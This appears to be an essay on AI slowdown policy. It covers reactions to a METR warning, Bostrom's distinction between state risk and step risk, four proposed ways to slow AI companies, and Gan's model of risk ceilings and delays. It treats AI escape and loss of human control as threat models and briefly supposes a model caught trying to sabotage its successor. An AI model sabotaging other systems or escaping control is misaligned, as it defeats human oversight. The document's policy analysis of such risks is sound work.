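These events count against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's argument. Before any catastrophe, a company announced that an alarm it had designed had gone off. People also noticed. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate on the day it came out, and Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and also called for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

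But people disagreed about what the alarm meant. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had already been describing the same acceleration. Tom Davidson of Forethought became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*). Tadepalli still did not expect superintelligence in 2027. Outsiders could not settle the argument because Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's report.

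Despite the warning, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 that same week, and by early December no government had ordered a slowdown. Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that no recognised warning could come in time, but he was largely right that a warning would not produce agreement.

Later warnings may be harder to read, because the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). People can also choose the wrong warning sign. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. Anthropic has since updated its threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). A company can update a threshold to correct a badly chosen warning sign, but it can also do so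 to postpone the warning.

### State risk and step risk

The usual proposal is to slow down after a warning. Whether that helps depends on where the danger comes from. In 2014 Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up with the time spent in a dangerous situation, from step risk, which comes with each move to a new situation. A mountaineer faces state risk when spending a night near the summit, because a storm could come at any hour, and step risk when crossing a crevasse.

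An AI company takes a state risk every month it runs a model that might escape control, and a step risk when it trains a more capable model whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

Suppose AI improves in ten steps. Each step adds 0.02 to the total hazard, and each month spent at any level adds 0.01. If every step takes one month, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent. If every step takes three months, the step risk is still 0.2 but the state risk rises to 0.3. The total is now 0.5, and the chance of a catastrophe is 39 percent.

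So slowing down is harmful if nobody uses the extra time. If safety research during those months halves both kinds of hazard on average, the total falls to 0.25 and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 22 percent, lower than at full speed.

The economist Li Gan builds on this distinction in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In one scenario, a rule cuts the share of computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

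An early pause can help even then. During a 12-month pause at the start, the company runs only a fairly safe model while its computing power keeps growing. It then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because the company keeps running a model that is already dangerous. The benefit of an early pause depends on each step being equally risky however fast the company moves. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up after the pause could cancel the benefit.

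### Four ways to slow down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the United States to slow its leading AI companies. It was confident that the companies should slow down sharply once AI fully automates coding, which its members expected between 2027 and 2030. This recommendation is an if-then rule because it would apply whenever AI reached that point.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
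|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could store up training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide which uses count as AI research |
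| Risk ceiling | Each company may cause at most a 1 percent existential risk per month | Assessors must estimate the risk, and companies will put pressure on them |

The group prefers the risk ceiling if governments can carry it out well, because it rewards companies for becoming safer and not only for going slowly. For example, a company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model and fix the problem.

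A ceiling of 1 percent a month is extremely high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group thinks even 1 percent might be very hard to achieve while AI is improving so quickly.

### Can a government limit both the risk and the delay?

A government that slows its own companies also has to worry about rivals. It might therefore promise to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to never let AI fall more than a year behind the schedule it would have followed at full speed. Gan uses a model to show when a government can keep both promises.

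The model starts when AI has fully automated coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A company uses 50 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The ceiling on its hazard is about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each.

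Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so people would keep control of it for about 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling (2^5.8 is about 57).

In Gan's main scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research. The minimum time is therefore

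5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. But if safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the company needs 34 months, and no plan can keep both promises. Keeping both requires research to be at least 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as assumed. The government has to make its promises before it knows the true figure, which nobody has measured.

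Those 17 months leave no computing power for developing AI. Gan therefore considers a plan in which the company first does only safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so an eighth of it can then do the work that half did before. The company uses that eighth to follow its original development schedule one year late and spends the rest of its computing power on safety.

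This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work. At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of a catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the government could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the company could limit its safety research to seven and a half months, and customers would lose about 4 percent of that value.

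The risk in the plan is as low as 8 percent because safety research keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the 30 months. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling the whole time, the chance of a catastrophe would be 77 percent.

### How much to trust the 8 percent

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments and says they are not estimates. They include the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed and the year a rival would need to catch up. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the group's view that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated that each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

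Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, the final hazard would be about 4 times the ceiling instead of 57 times. The minimum time for safety research would be about 6 months, and both promises would be certain to fail only if research were less than about a fifth as productive as assumed.

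The plan also relies on early lessons applying to later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, studying safety first would keep both promises only if research were more productive than assumed. Gan does not address whether companies would comply, and assumes that assessors can measure the hazard.

The model is more useful for identifying what a government needs to find out. A government could tell which promises are realistic if it had better evidence about how much safety research reduces the danger and whether the results carry over to stronger AI models.

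It also gives a qualified answer to Bostrom's case for moving fast and pausing later. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start. Waiting about nine months is better only if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of the early lessons fade. Even then, waiting cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for pausing at the start.

### A trigger still needs a timing estimate

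Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it fails when AI arrives later. A plan tied to a warning sign can avoid both problems, but only if the time between the sign and the point of no return is longer than the time needed to notice the sign and put the response in place.

Suppose AI passes a threshold 18 months before the point of no return. People take four months to agree that it has, and another 12 to put a safeguard in place, which leaves two months to spare. If AI improves twice as fast, the 18 months become nine, and the safeguard is seven months late. Whoever chooses the threshold therefore has to estimate how quickly the danger will follow it, even though they don't need to know when AI will reach it.

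Noticing a warning sign late is especially dangerous if progress speeds up. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. A warning that came with half the range still ahead would leave only three months to act.

People can respond to a warning sign faster if they do the slow work beforehand. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order a pause with almost no preparation, but a risk ceiling needs trained assessors with access to the companies. It recommends testing all four options now, starting with a rule that companies spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on safety research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends preparing before anyone knows whether a slowdown will be necessary, partly because a frightened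 public might otherwise demand badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

Decisions tied to warning signs still depend partly on dates, because someone has to decide when to start preparing. Shah and colleagues say that developers can prepare safeguards against misuse "based on forecasts of when the threshold will be achieved". If the forecast date is three years too late, a company could see a clear warning sign and have no safeguard ready.

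The response also can't last forever if a rival keeps going. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows development just enough to stay below the risk ceiling takes up that whole year if safety research is as productive as assumed. At half that productivity the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52.

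A government in that position would have to accept more risk, let the rival overtake it, or reach an agreement with it. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, but would take longer to set up than a domestic rule. If negotiators waited for the warning sign, the year might run out before they agreed on who would inspect the data centres.
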